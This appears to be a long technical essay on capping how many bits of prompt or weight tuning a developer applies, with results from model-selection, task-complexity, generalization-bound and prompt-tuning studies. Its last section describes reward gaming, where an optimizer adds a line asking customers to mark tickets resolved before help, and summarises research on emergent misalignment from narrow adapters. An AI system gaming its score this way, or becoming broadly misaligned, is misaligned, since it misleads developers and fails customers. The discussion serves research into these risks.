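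| Pipeline and benchmark | GPT-4o throughout | GPT-4o with MIPROv2 | Best single model throughout | LLMSelector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refine, LiveCodeBench | 86% | 87% | 89% | 95% |
| Self-refine, CommonGenHard | 44% | 71% | 75% | 84% |
| Debate, SimpleQA | 20% | 22% | 21% | 28% |
| Debate, FEVER | 64% | 68% | 65% | 70% |
| Locate-solve, TableArithmetic | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Locate-solve, TableBias | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

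LLMSelector beat MIPROv2 on every benchmark, but the comparison favored LLMSelector, which could use any of the ten models while MIPROv2 could use only GPT-4o. On CommonGenHard, which asks for a paragraph containing 20 to 30 given concepts, using Llama 3.1 405B throughout scored 75% with no tuning, four points more than GPT-4o with optimized prompts. Chen and colleagues also allowed MIPROv2 few demonstrations. LLMSelector beat the best single model by five to nine points on the first four benchmarks. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are little guide to how current models perform, but differences in current models' strengths would have the same effect.

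The perfect scores come from artificial tasks. In TableArithmetic, each pipeline has to find one entry in a table of 200 and answer a question such as "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but treated 10.9 as less than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro got the comparison right but often picked the wrong entry. Using Claude for the first call and Gemini for the second solved every problem.

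The same task shows why outer optimization can miss a good combination. Starting with GPT-4o mini in both places, replacing only the first model did not raise the final score, because the second still got the arithmetic wrong. Replacing only the second did not help either. A search that changed one model at a time and used only the final score therefore kept the original pair. LLMSelector also uses another language model to judge each step separately, so it can keep a better first model before the final score improves. It tried 10 of the 25 possible combinations of five models, while random search had to try all 25 to be sure of finding the best.

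Choosing a model takes so few bits because the description length does not count the skills that each complete model already has. A 20-bit cap on the help desk would rule out most rewritten prompts and every adapter in ordinary use, but an optimizer could still replace all three of the help desk's models.

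## Prompts, adapters and training data compared on one scale

### The shortest program that reaches a score

How many bits a change takes depends on what the untuned system can already do, and this is as true of prompts and adapters as it is of choosing models. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use this dependence to measure all of them on one scale. They define a task by the inputs that may come up, how often each one does, and a rule for scoring answers. For someone who has a model with weights θ, the complexity of a task T at a target score δ is

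C(T, δ | θ) = min { |P| : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

Here P is a program that can run the model, and |P| is its length in bits. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that gets the model to score at least δ.

Description length is the number of bits needed to rebuild one particular tuned system. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program of any kind that scores high enough, so it may be far smaller. A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems without using a model would need code to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long, though nobody knows how long.

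In the experiments, a program is a Python script and a file that the script loads. Standard software libraries do not count towards the program's length. A prompt program stores demonstrations, with or without a written explanation of the task, and puts them before every input. A data program stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them when it starts, and answers with the tuned model. An adapter program stores the trained weights of a LoRA adapter at 16 bits each. In a variant called Bayesian-LoRA, training also sets each adapter's rank and the precision of its weights, which saves bits.

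The model itself compresses the prompts and training examples by arithmetic coding, which uses about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. In a data program, the model compresses each batch of examples just before training on it, so later batches take fewer bits if training on the earlier ones helps the model predict them. The program can decompress the batches because it repeats the same training.

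As with description length, no procedure can compute the minimum length in general. Each program that reaches a score gives only an upper bound, because a shorter one may exist. For example, zip compression shortened model weights by about a fifth, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues left it out because it slowed the experiments. They also tried storing a few batches of data with trained numbers that set how strongly each batch's update counts. This did not beat the simpler programs, and they could not tell whether those programs were already near the minimum. The length also does not include the search that produced the program.

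### Which change works best at which length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, as saved after the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple rules such as avoiding commas. For each model and task, they tried many settings and kept the programs that no other program matched or beat on both length and score.

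Prompt programs did best at the shortest lengths, data programs at medium lengths and adapter programs at the longest, though the boundaries varied between models and tasks. The three untuned models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. Its length suggests it was a prompt program, in which case the script took 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt only about 650. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) reached 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better. The 4,358-bit program therefore captured about 87% of the gain if the untuned 32B model solved 29.6% of the problems, and more if it solved fewer.

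In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. In instruction following, all three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores.

As in the steering-vector experiments, the low starting scores in mathematics may partly reflect wrongly formatted answers. One demonstration can fix the format, so the first jump in scores may overstate the real gain.

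The comparison also puts adapters at a disadvantage, because all the training was supervised. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter on models of this size usually has millions of parameters, so adapter programs were unlikely to be short. With reinforcement learning, TinyLoRA brought a model to 95% on the same mathematics test using only 120 trained parameters, which take at most 3,840 bits. That model had much more prior training than the models compared here, so the scores are not comparable, but adapters that small could change which method does best at short lengths.

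The help desk's developer would probably do best with a short prompt under a cap of 5,000 bits. If the cap were a million bits, storing a selection of old tickets and training on them might work better. Such a data program can change every weight in the model because it stores the training examples instead of the weight changes.

### The training that comes before a small change

Post-training is the supervised and reinforcement learning that turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. To see how it affects task complexity, Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the mathematics and instruction-following tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B. They tested each model with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training.

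With random weights, no program got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% in mathematics. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6% and was 5 million bits long (about 600 kilobytes). The best program for instruction following took 25 million bits (about 3 megabytes). SmolLM3's mathematics score did not level off until programs reached 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, lengthening programs beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved any score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the length needed for high performance at under a kilobyte. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

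The 6.2-gigabyte figure is probably far too high. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take 48 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes, so this program appears to be a copy of the whole fine-tuned model. By the paper's count, the mathematics training set takes only 30 million bits, or about four megabytes, and a program containing that data and the same settings could repeat the training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar point about a method that compresses the changes from fine-tuning to one bit per weight, which still takes a hundred times as many bits as the data. For SmolLM3, post-training probably reduced the program length from about four megabytes to about one kilobyte, still a reduction of several thousand times.

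Some of that reduction may come from practice for the tests, because the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. To separate this effect, Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested translation and e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but they published those curves without discussing them. Post-training may also not account for all of the reduction, because both models had a middle stage of training between the two versions. For SmolLM3, that stage used 12.8 terabytes of text, compared with 150 gigabytes for post-training.

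Whichever stage was responsible, the short programs depend on expensive earlier training. A simple inequality shows how:

C(T, δ | pretrained) ≤ C(T, δ | post-trained) + L + constant

L is the number of bits needed to turn the pretrained model into the post-trained one. A one-kilobyte program for the post-trained model gives a short program for the pretrained model only if L is also small. Nobody has measured L, but with 150 gigabytes of training data it could be very large, though much of it would be useful for other tasks.

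Many of the best results with small changes come from models that had already been through post-training, including TinyLoRA's 13 parameters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the optimized prompts for GPT-4.1 mini. With 196 parameters, TinyLoRA recovered a much smaller share of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, than on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Thinking Machines Lab's rank-1 adapters worked on base models, but they had millions of parameters. Capping the size of a change may therefore lose little of the gain only when the model has already had extensive tuning without a cap.

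This doesn't necessarily defeat the purpose of a cap on the help desk, because the companies that trained its models were not optimizing for resolved tickets. But the cap has to specify a starting point. Otherwise, a firm could fine-tune a model on a million resolved tickets, call the result its untuned system, and then keep all later changes within a kilobyte. Counting from the pretrained model would close this loophole, but it would probably rule out almost every assistant in use.

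### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while later tuning teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means adapting a model to its tasks and its users' preferences. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough for this tuning.

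To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. LIMA's training data came to about 750,000 tokens, which at roughly one bit per token is less than 100 kilobytes of information.

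But people's preferences depend partly on style, which the hypothesis says a little tuning can change. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used objectively scored tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. As they trained Llama and Mistral models on more examples, accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples.

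In one comparison, Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% of GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 GSM8K examples. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it chose the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model's 0.24% of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge to measure how much a cap reduces performance could miss most of the reduction.

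Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Formatting improved quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. In mathematics, the total number of mistakes correlated slightly more strongly with reasoning errors than with formatting errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93), but with only four training set sizes compared, the small difference means little.

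Other papers raise similar doubts. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that earlier studies showed that superficial methods work to some degree but didn't measure how much of tuning is superficial. It defines superficial gains as those a model can get by training only its output layer, and by that definition the gain on GSM8K is not entirely superficial. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier findings suggested.

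Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that training only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so it is a poor test of how little information tuning needs. In response to Raghavendra and colleagues, they argue that the target score is part of the definition. Higher scores can require longer programs, so accuracy that keeps rising with more data does not contradict the hypothesis.

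This makes the hypothesis clearer but also much harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to decide how short a program must be, or how high its score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. Their version also requires tasks to be complex without the model, and they could not measure this complexity. And a count of bits does not show whether they encode a format or a way of reasoning, which was the original dispute.

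Setting a hard cap requires only the curve of score against length, but the measured curves may level off too early. Olmo3 32B stopped at 78.4% in mathematics, below the 82.8% that the much smaller SmolLM3 reached after post-training, so more training could probably have raised Olmo3's score. If so, 4,358 bits would recover less than the reported 87% when measured against unlimited tuning.

### Prompts alone, weights alone and both

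Prompt programs use the fewest bits, so a tight cap on bits might allow changes only to prompts. Three studies have compared tuning prompts alone, weights alone, and both together on the same tasks.

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) introduced BetterTogether in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*. This method chooses demonstrations from a pipeline's own successful runs, trains a LoRA adapter on the successful runs of the improved pipeline, and then chooses demonstrations again for the tuned model. Soylu and colleagues tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

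Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, tune prompts and an adapter together with a method called E-SPL. E-SPL keeps a growing collection of system prompts, standing instructions that go before every input. In each round, the model attempts each problem five times under each of three prompts. E-SPL uses the results to train a rank-32 adapter by reinforcement learning and to rank the prompts. A frozen copy of the original model then compares successful and failed attempts and edits the best prompt. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-v3.1, which has 671 billion weights, for mathematics and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for answering questions with a search tool.

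In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how to diagnose faults in cloud software. In their pipeline, a 14-billion-parameter model plans the investigation and other model calls run the commands. They trained an adapter for the planner by reinforcement learning on 23 tasks, with a language model scoring each step. The prompts came from another tuned model, which read a failed attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at each task and wrote a corrected plan.

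The table gives percentage scores and the shares calculated from them. The BetterTogether scores are averages over three models. All three studies tuned weights through LoRA, so none includes an uncapped run, and each share is relative to the gain from tuning both.

| Study | Test | Untuned | Prompts | Weights | Both | Share for prompts | Share for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soylu and colleagues | HotPotQA | 20.7 | 38.0 | 23.3 | 39.7 | 91% | 14% |
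| | GSM8K | 45.7 | 50.1 | 46.6 | 50.0 | 102% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | AIME 2025 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 73% | 64% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 52.7 | 69% | 80% |
| | BeyondAIME | 36.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 45.1 | 41% | 27% |
| | Search | – | 34.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Cloud faults | 24.9 | 29.7 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 54% | 97% |

In BetterTogether, choosing demonstrations captured nearly the whole gain, but the weight tuning was weak. The adapter learned only from the model's own successes on up to 1,000 training examples. On a third task, classifying iris flowers, the untuned Llama 2 scored zero, so weight tuning alone had too few successes to learn from. Soylu and colleagues report that some combination of prompt and weight tuning did best in seven of nine model-task pairs. But they tried three sequences, and the full sequence in the table beat a single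 round of prompt tuning in only five pairs. They acknowledge that a stronger fine-tuning method might remove the need to tune prompts.

A follow-up, *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025), tuned the weights with reinforcement learning and again found that combining weight tuning with prompt optimization worked best in most settings. It also used LoRA and 8-billion-parameter models.

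Zhang and colleagues call prompt and weight tuning deeply synergistic, but on AIME and HMMT the separate gains add up to more than the combined gain, so they partly overlap. On AIME, tuning prompts gained 8.7 points, tuning weights 7.7, and tuning both 12.0. The results on BeyondAIME, whose test problems are at least as hard as the training problems, support the claim better. Tuning both gained 8.6 points there, while the separate gains total 5.8. Three runs of E-SPL on BeyondAIME averaged 44.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4, while reinforcement learning with three times as many attempts per prompt reached 39.2%. Most of the other results come from single runs.

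One reason to combine the methods is that reinforcement learning gets no signal from problems the model never solves. *P^2O* (2026) searches for prompts that help the model solve these problems some of the time, then trains the weights on those solutions. In such a system, a prompt could affect the final weights even if the developer later removes it.

E-SPL's prompts are short. One evolved mathematics prompt had 30 principles, and the method encourages principles of at most 32 words, so the list would be under 1,000 words. In AOI, a tuned model writes a separate plan for each task after seeing a failed attempt. A cap would have to count that model too. A single fixed prompt would probably recover less than the 54% in the table.

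Adding these plans to the trained planner raised AOI's average by 0.3 points on 37 tasks, which is well within the noise. Yang and colleagues call the plans and the trained planner complementary because training the planner raised success at finding root causes by 21.8 points over the untuned pipeline, while they credit the plans with more consistent fault detection. But when the trained planner also received the plans, its detection rate rose from 64.0% to 72.5% and its success at finding root causes fell from 29.1% to 25.0%. The pipeline solved 54% of tasks in at least one run without tuning and 49% with every form of tuning. The gain in average success therefore came from solving the same kinds of task more reliably.

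On a larger set of 63 held-out tasks, training the planner raised average success from 33.7% to 42.9%. Nearly all of the gain came from detecting that something was wrong, where success rose from 65.5% to 90.9%, while success at locating the fault fell from 22.7% to 18.2%. With the same pattern, the help desk would recognize more broken installations but identify the broken part less often.

A developer cannot tell from the type of task, such as whether it involves tools, how much they would lose by tuning only prompts. Tuning weights worked better than tuning prompts in both AOI and E-SPL's search task. But tuning prompts worked much better on HotPotQA, which also requires searching, in both BetterTogether and the GEPA experiments, and E-SPL's search task even includes HotPotQA questions. The results vary with the model, the feedback and the quality of the weight tuning.

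## Mathematical guarantees for small updates

The results so far are measurements on particular test problems, but small changes also make a mathematical guarantee possible. If a change takes few bits to describe, a developer can use the tuned system's score on its training problems to calculate a minimum for its average score on new ones. This is a reason to cap tuning regardless of one's view of composite systems.

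### Why a short change cannot fit many accidents

A system can do well on its training problems because it has learned something general or because an update happens to suit those particular problems. If a developer fixes one update before seeing any problems, its score on m problems can exceed its true average only by luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that it does so by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). With 7,500 problems, the chance of exceeding the true average by five percentage points or more is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

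An optimizer picks its update after seeing the scores, so the calculation has to cover every update it could have picked. Thirteen 16-bit parameters have 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, or about 4 × 10⁶². Multiplying this number by the chance that one setting produces a given gain by luck gives an upper bound on the chance that any setting does. For a gain of five points, the bound is far above 1, so it can't rule out luck. The chance falls very fast as the gain grows. For ten points it is about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ per setting, so the chance that any setting gains that much by luck is at most 0.3%. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 48 million settings, which is too many for the bound to rule out even a lucky gain of 100 points.

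In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) give the general rule, which they describe as folklore. If k bits are enough to describe a model, its score on N problems is very probably within c√(k/N) of its true average, where c is a small constant.

### A bound for reinforcement learning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extended this argument to models that sample their answers at random. The results then depend on chance in both the choice of problems and the sampling. The proof handles the sampling by adding a random number to the model's score for each possible token and taking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The random numbers do not depend on the update, so the proof can treat them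 as part of the sample, like the problems.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible update h satisfies

R(h) ≥ R̂(h) − Δ (1 + 1/√n) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

R(h) is the average reward on new problems from the same source. R̂(h) is the average on the m training problems, with n sampled answers to each. Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, which is 1 for pass or fail. C is the length of the update in bits, in a format the developer chose beforehand, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is false. The term C ln 2 reflects the number of possible updates, 2 ln C accounts for marking where the update's description ends, and 1/√n accounts for randomness in the sampled answers.

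Everything after the minus sign is a penalty on the training score. With n = 64 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these penalties for pass-or-fail rewards:

| Change | Bits | Training problems | Penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 parameters | 208 | 7,500 | 11.6 |
| 120 parameters | 1,920 | 7,500 | 33.7 |
| Rank-1 adapter, 3 million parameters | 48 million | 7,500 | about 5,300 |
| Prompt of 500 tokens | 8,500 | 300 | 353 |
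| Prompt of 500 tokens | 8,500 | 456,000 | 9.1 |

A penalty above 100 points gives no information. The rank-1 adapter would need about 1.6 billion problems to lower its penalty to that of the 13 parameters.

The first two rows match the size of the training set that Morris and colleagues used for TinyLoRA on school mathematics. With 13 trained parameters, their model scored 91% on test problems. If its training score was similar, the guaranteed accuracy is about 79%. They give two scores for the untuned model, 76% and 88.2%, and the guarantee exceeds only the lower one, so it may not prove that tuning helped. With 120 parameters, the measured accuracy rises to 95%, but the guaranteed accuracy falls to about 61%.

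The bound also applies to prompts, because the proof depends only on the length of a change, not on whether it alters weights or text. Each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000 takes 17 bits, so a 500-token prompt takes 8,500. Whether such a prompt has a useful guarantee depends entirely on the number of examples. To keep the penalty at ten points, a developer needs about 44 examples per bit for a long update and somewhat more per bit for a short one. A help desk with 5,000 scored tickets could meet that limit using an update of up to about 96 bits, or six 16-bit parameters.

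The description has to make sense to someone who has not seen the training problems. This rules out a shortcut that works for description length in general, which is to give a list of rewards to a reader who already has the problems and the training program and can rerun the training. Arora and Zhang could use such a shortcut, without counting the training images toward the description length, because their bound concerns a separate set of test images. They described how to train ResNet-152, a large image classifier, in 426 to 729 bits, depending on how much the reader already knows. Its measured error was 4.5%, and the upper bound on its true error was 7.4% to 8.5%.

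### Progressive RLVR

A useful guarantee needs a high training score and a very short update. Zhu and colleagues designed a procedure called Progressive RLVR to get both:

1. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The teacher is Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, plus a rank-64 LoRA adapter.
2. They distil the teacher into a student, which is the same base model with a TinyLoRA adapter. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.
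3. They quantize the student's adapter by rounding every trained number to one of five values.

The student has 16 trained numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in all. After rounding, each takes between 0.8 and 2 bits. The total bit count also includes 80 bits to list the five values and four bits to record which of ten rounding schemes gave the best result.

Zhu and colleagues tested this in four domains. In one of them, Text-to-SQL, the model translates a question into a database query and has up to five turns to explore the database. The penalties below are calculated from the lengths they report.

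| Domain | Training problems | Bits in the update | Penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Zhu and colleagues scored the student on 4,096 randomly chosen problems instead of the whole training set, which adds 2.2 points to each penalty. They report guaranteed accuracies 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untuned model's.

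The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. These figures are ratios of raw scores, like the 90% in the intrinsic-dimension results, so the students captured a smaller share of the gain. The 51-point lead comes from Text-to-SQL, where the untuned model scored about 5%. An answer counted only if the model put its query between the right tags, so much of that lead may come from learning the format.

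When Zhu and colleagues trained the TinyLoRA student by reinforcement learning without a teacher, the bound was 15% lower on average than with distillation. They attribute the difference to distillation giving the student feedback on every token instead of one reward per answer. When they replaced TinyLoRA with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the bound was uninformative for the 4-billion-parameter model. For a model half that size, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the untuned model's.

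All of this needed hundreds of thousands of problems with automatic checks, which few developers have. Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody has shown such short updates work on much larger models. The experiments in which larger models needed fewer trained parameters give some reason to expect they would.

### Capacity in the search and in the result

On average, the student's update was 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, but the bound does not depend on the teacher's size. The theorem covers all possible updates at once, so the bound holds regardless of how the developer found the final one. Zhu and colleagues treat this as an advantage because a developer can search with as much capacity as necessary and compress afterwards.

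A hard cap can limit either the final change or every adapter used during tuning, and these are different policies. Progressive RLVR would comply with a rule that the final change must fit in 8,000 bits, but not with a rule that no adapter used during tuning may exceed 8,000 bits. If an unrestricted teacher at the help desk found that discouraging customers raises the score, the first rule would let the developer pass that habit on to the student, as long as the student's final change fit in 8,000 bits.

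Limiting the number of trials can also give a guarantee when the final change is long. In Chen's experiment with GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, a simple search wrote 20 prompts and kept the one that did best on 15 validation problems. The search wrote the prompts without looking at those problems, so the choice takes only 4.3 bits, however long the winning prompt is. For N candidates that exist before the scoring, the penalty is

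√[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

With 20 candidates, 15 problems and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 45 points. The winning prompt's score fell by 32 points between validation and test. With 300 validation problems the penalty would be ten points, but a bound based on the token count of a 500-token prompt would still be uninformative. A developer with a few hundred examples therefore gets a much better guarantee from limiting the number of candidates than from limiting the length of the prompt.

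A developer who sets some problems aside until tuning is over needs neither limit. For this case, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound without the terms in C. With the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and 64 answers to each, the penalty is 4.2 points for an update of any size, including full fine-tuning, which is lower than the 11.6 points for 13 parameters.

Unlike a score on a held-out test, the bound in bits stays valid when developers reuse the same problems. Arora and Zhang explain that when developers design each new model after seeing how earlier ones did on a test of N problems, the error in the measured score can grow as √(t/N) after t models. The test could therefore become useless once t exceeds N. If every model has a description of at most k bits, the error stays around √(k/N) however many models they try. The worst case may be rare, since a study that Arora and Zhang cite found little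 overfitting of this kind in a hundred Kaggle contests. But a help desk that tunes its system every month against the same tickets would have reason to worry.

It may also be possible to leave a model's capacity unrestricted and measure afterwards how much information it kept from its training data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, split the data into blocks, train on the blocks so far, and count the bits needed to encode the correct labels in the next block. They add up these counts and subtract the bits needed to encode all the labels with the final model. If the final model fits its training labels almost perfectly, the remainder is, on average, an upper limit on that model's description length. On two datasets of small images, the remainder had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. Models tuned by reinforcement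 learning often fail many of their training problems, so it is unclear whether the proof applies to them.

### Bounds for prompts

Encoding every token in 17 bits treats all strings of tokens as equally likely. A language model can give ordinary sentences much shorter codes. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) replaces C ln 2 in a similar bound with −ln p, where p is the probability that the language model LLaMA-7B gives to the prompt.

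Akinwande and colleagues tested this on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image. To classify an image, a developer writes one prompt for each class and picks the class whose prompt matches best. The researchers built prompts one token at a time, each time adding the token that most reduced the training error. For ImageNet, they used prompts that people had written. The table gives error rates in percent, and the bounds are upper limits on the error.

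| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Bound, all tokens equally likely | Bound with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
| OfficeHome | 7.0 | 11.5 | 60.1 | 26.0 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 31.9 |

Akinwande and colleagues also replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. A network that can change all its weights can memorize random labels, but the tuned prompts had too little capacity to do so, and their accuracy on the training and test images fell together.

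A method with a better guarantee can still perform worse in practice. With only 20 images per class on CIFAR-10, the tuned prompts had a bound of 63.4% and a test error of 13.8%. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's internal features had a bound above 100%, but its test error was 3.8%, less than a third of the prompts' error.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, report that bounds of this kind usually give no information with fewer than about 1,000 examples. They shortened the code further by first showing the language model a sentence about the task, which was to detect hate speech. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" then took about 25 bits. With 150 to 300 examples, they could guarantee an error below 46.8%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin flip. The measured test error was 11.2%.

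When Madras and colleagues optimized for accuracy alone, the search produced a longer prompt of about 120 bits. It had a lower training error than the short prompt (8.7% versus 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1% versus 11.2%). The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so this does not show that the short prompt is better, but keeping the prompt short did not visibly increase test error.

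Prompts for pipelines are much longer. Arora and Zhang estimate that English takes about one bit per character, so a 500-token prompt of about 2,000 characters would take about 2,000 bits instead of 8,500. With 300 examples, the reinforcement learning formula would still give a penalty of 172 points.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

The bounds hold only if new problems come from the same source as the training problems. This condition fails for a help desk whenever its company releases a new product. On IFBench, whose test includes new types of rules, Chen's winning prompt scored 45 points lower than it had in validation.

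A developer can calculate a new guarantee from a labelled sample of the new source. Zhu and colleagues did this for students working outside their training domain. On general knowledge, the student trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy 25.9 points above the untuned model's score. On mathematics, the student trained on Text-to-SQL had a guaranteed accuracy four points below the untuned model's score.

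The base model must also be independent of the training problems. If it saw them in pretraining, it may have memorized their answers, and a very short update could make it recall them. The training score would be high and C small, so the formula would give a high guaranteed score, but the model could still fail on new problems. Arora and Zhang illustrate the condition with an expert who knows everything up to the moment someone creates the test, then sleeps until it is time to read the description. Anything the expert learned in between could include information about the test.

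Qwen models may well break this condition. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B but no memorization effect in Llama or OLMo. Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, and took their mathematics problems from a collection published in 2024. Their guarantee for mathematics therefore rests on an assumption that may be false, and they do not list contamination among their limitations. Akinwande and colleagues state the same assumption and say they could not verify it because CLIP's training data is not public. The help desk could avoid the problem by tuning only on tickets that customers wrote after the base model's release.

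Finally, the guarantee covers only the average of the measured reward, which may be a poor stand-in for what the developer wants. A high average can also hide rare but serious failures. Madras and colleagues mention Prompt Risk Control, which uses validation data to limit other quantities, such as the loss in the worst 5% of cases. It still depends on how the developer scores each case. If the help desk had a guarantee that customers would mark at least 60% of new tickets as resolved, some of those tickets could come from customers who had given up.

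## Whether small updates keep behaviour within bounds

### Noise and flaws in the score

A tuned system can get a high score by fitting accidental features of its training problems or by exploiting a flaw in the score itself. Limiting the number of bits in the update limits this overfitting, as the guarantees for short updates show. It does much less to prevent the system from exploiting a flaw, because that may take very few bits.

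An optimizer could add ten words to the help desk's drafting prompt: "Ask customers to mark the ticket resolved before you help." The score is the share of customers who mark their ticket as resolved, so it would probably rise even if the replies got no better. Encoding the sentence takes about 187 bits at 17 bits per token, fewer than the 208 bits in TinyLoRA's 13 parameters, and about 58 bits at roughly one bit per character.

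A held-out test would not reveal this problem, because new customers can click the same button. The score would therefore stay high on new tickets, whereas a score that rose by luck would fall. The guarantees would not rule out the problem either, because they cover only the measured reward.

Genuine improvements are sometimes shorter than exploits, but this isn't guaranteed, so a cap could even leave the exploit as the only option. Suppose learning the manuals for a new product takes 20,000 bits and would help many more customers, while the ten-word sentence raises the score almost as much. An optimizer without a cap could do both, but one capped at 1,000 bits has room only for the sentence.

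### Misalignment from a narrow adapter

An update can also change behaviour far outside the task it is meant for. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes answers that praised dictators and recommended crimes, and notes that the effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

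Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a very small adapter on narrowly harmful data can make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. With larger adapters, up to 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A single rank-1 adapter on one feed-forward matrix of Qwen2.5-14B, with about 19,000 parameters, also produced misaligned answers. Rank-1 adapters on all of that model's large matrices have about 4.3 million parameters.

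Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this with a rank-1 adapter on the same model. They trained it on risky financial advice, asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each, and had another model grade the answers. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model's behaviour and protect it from a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared. They concluded that emergent misalignment exists but is more fragile than earlier work suggested.

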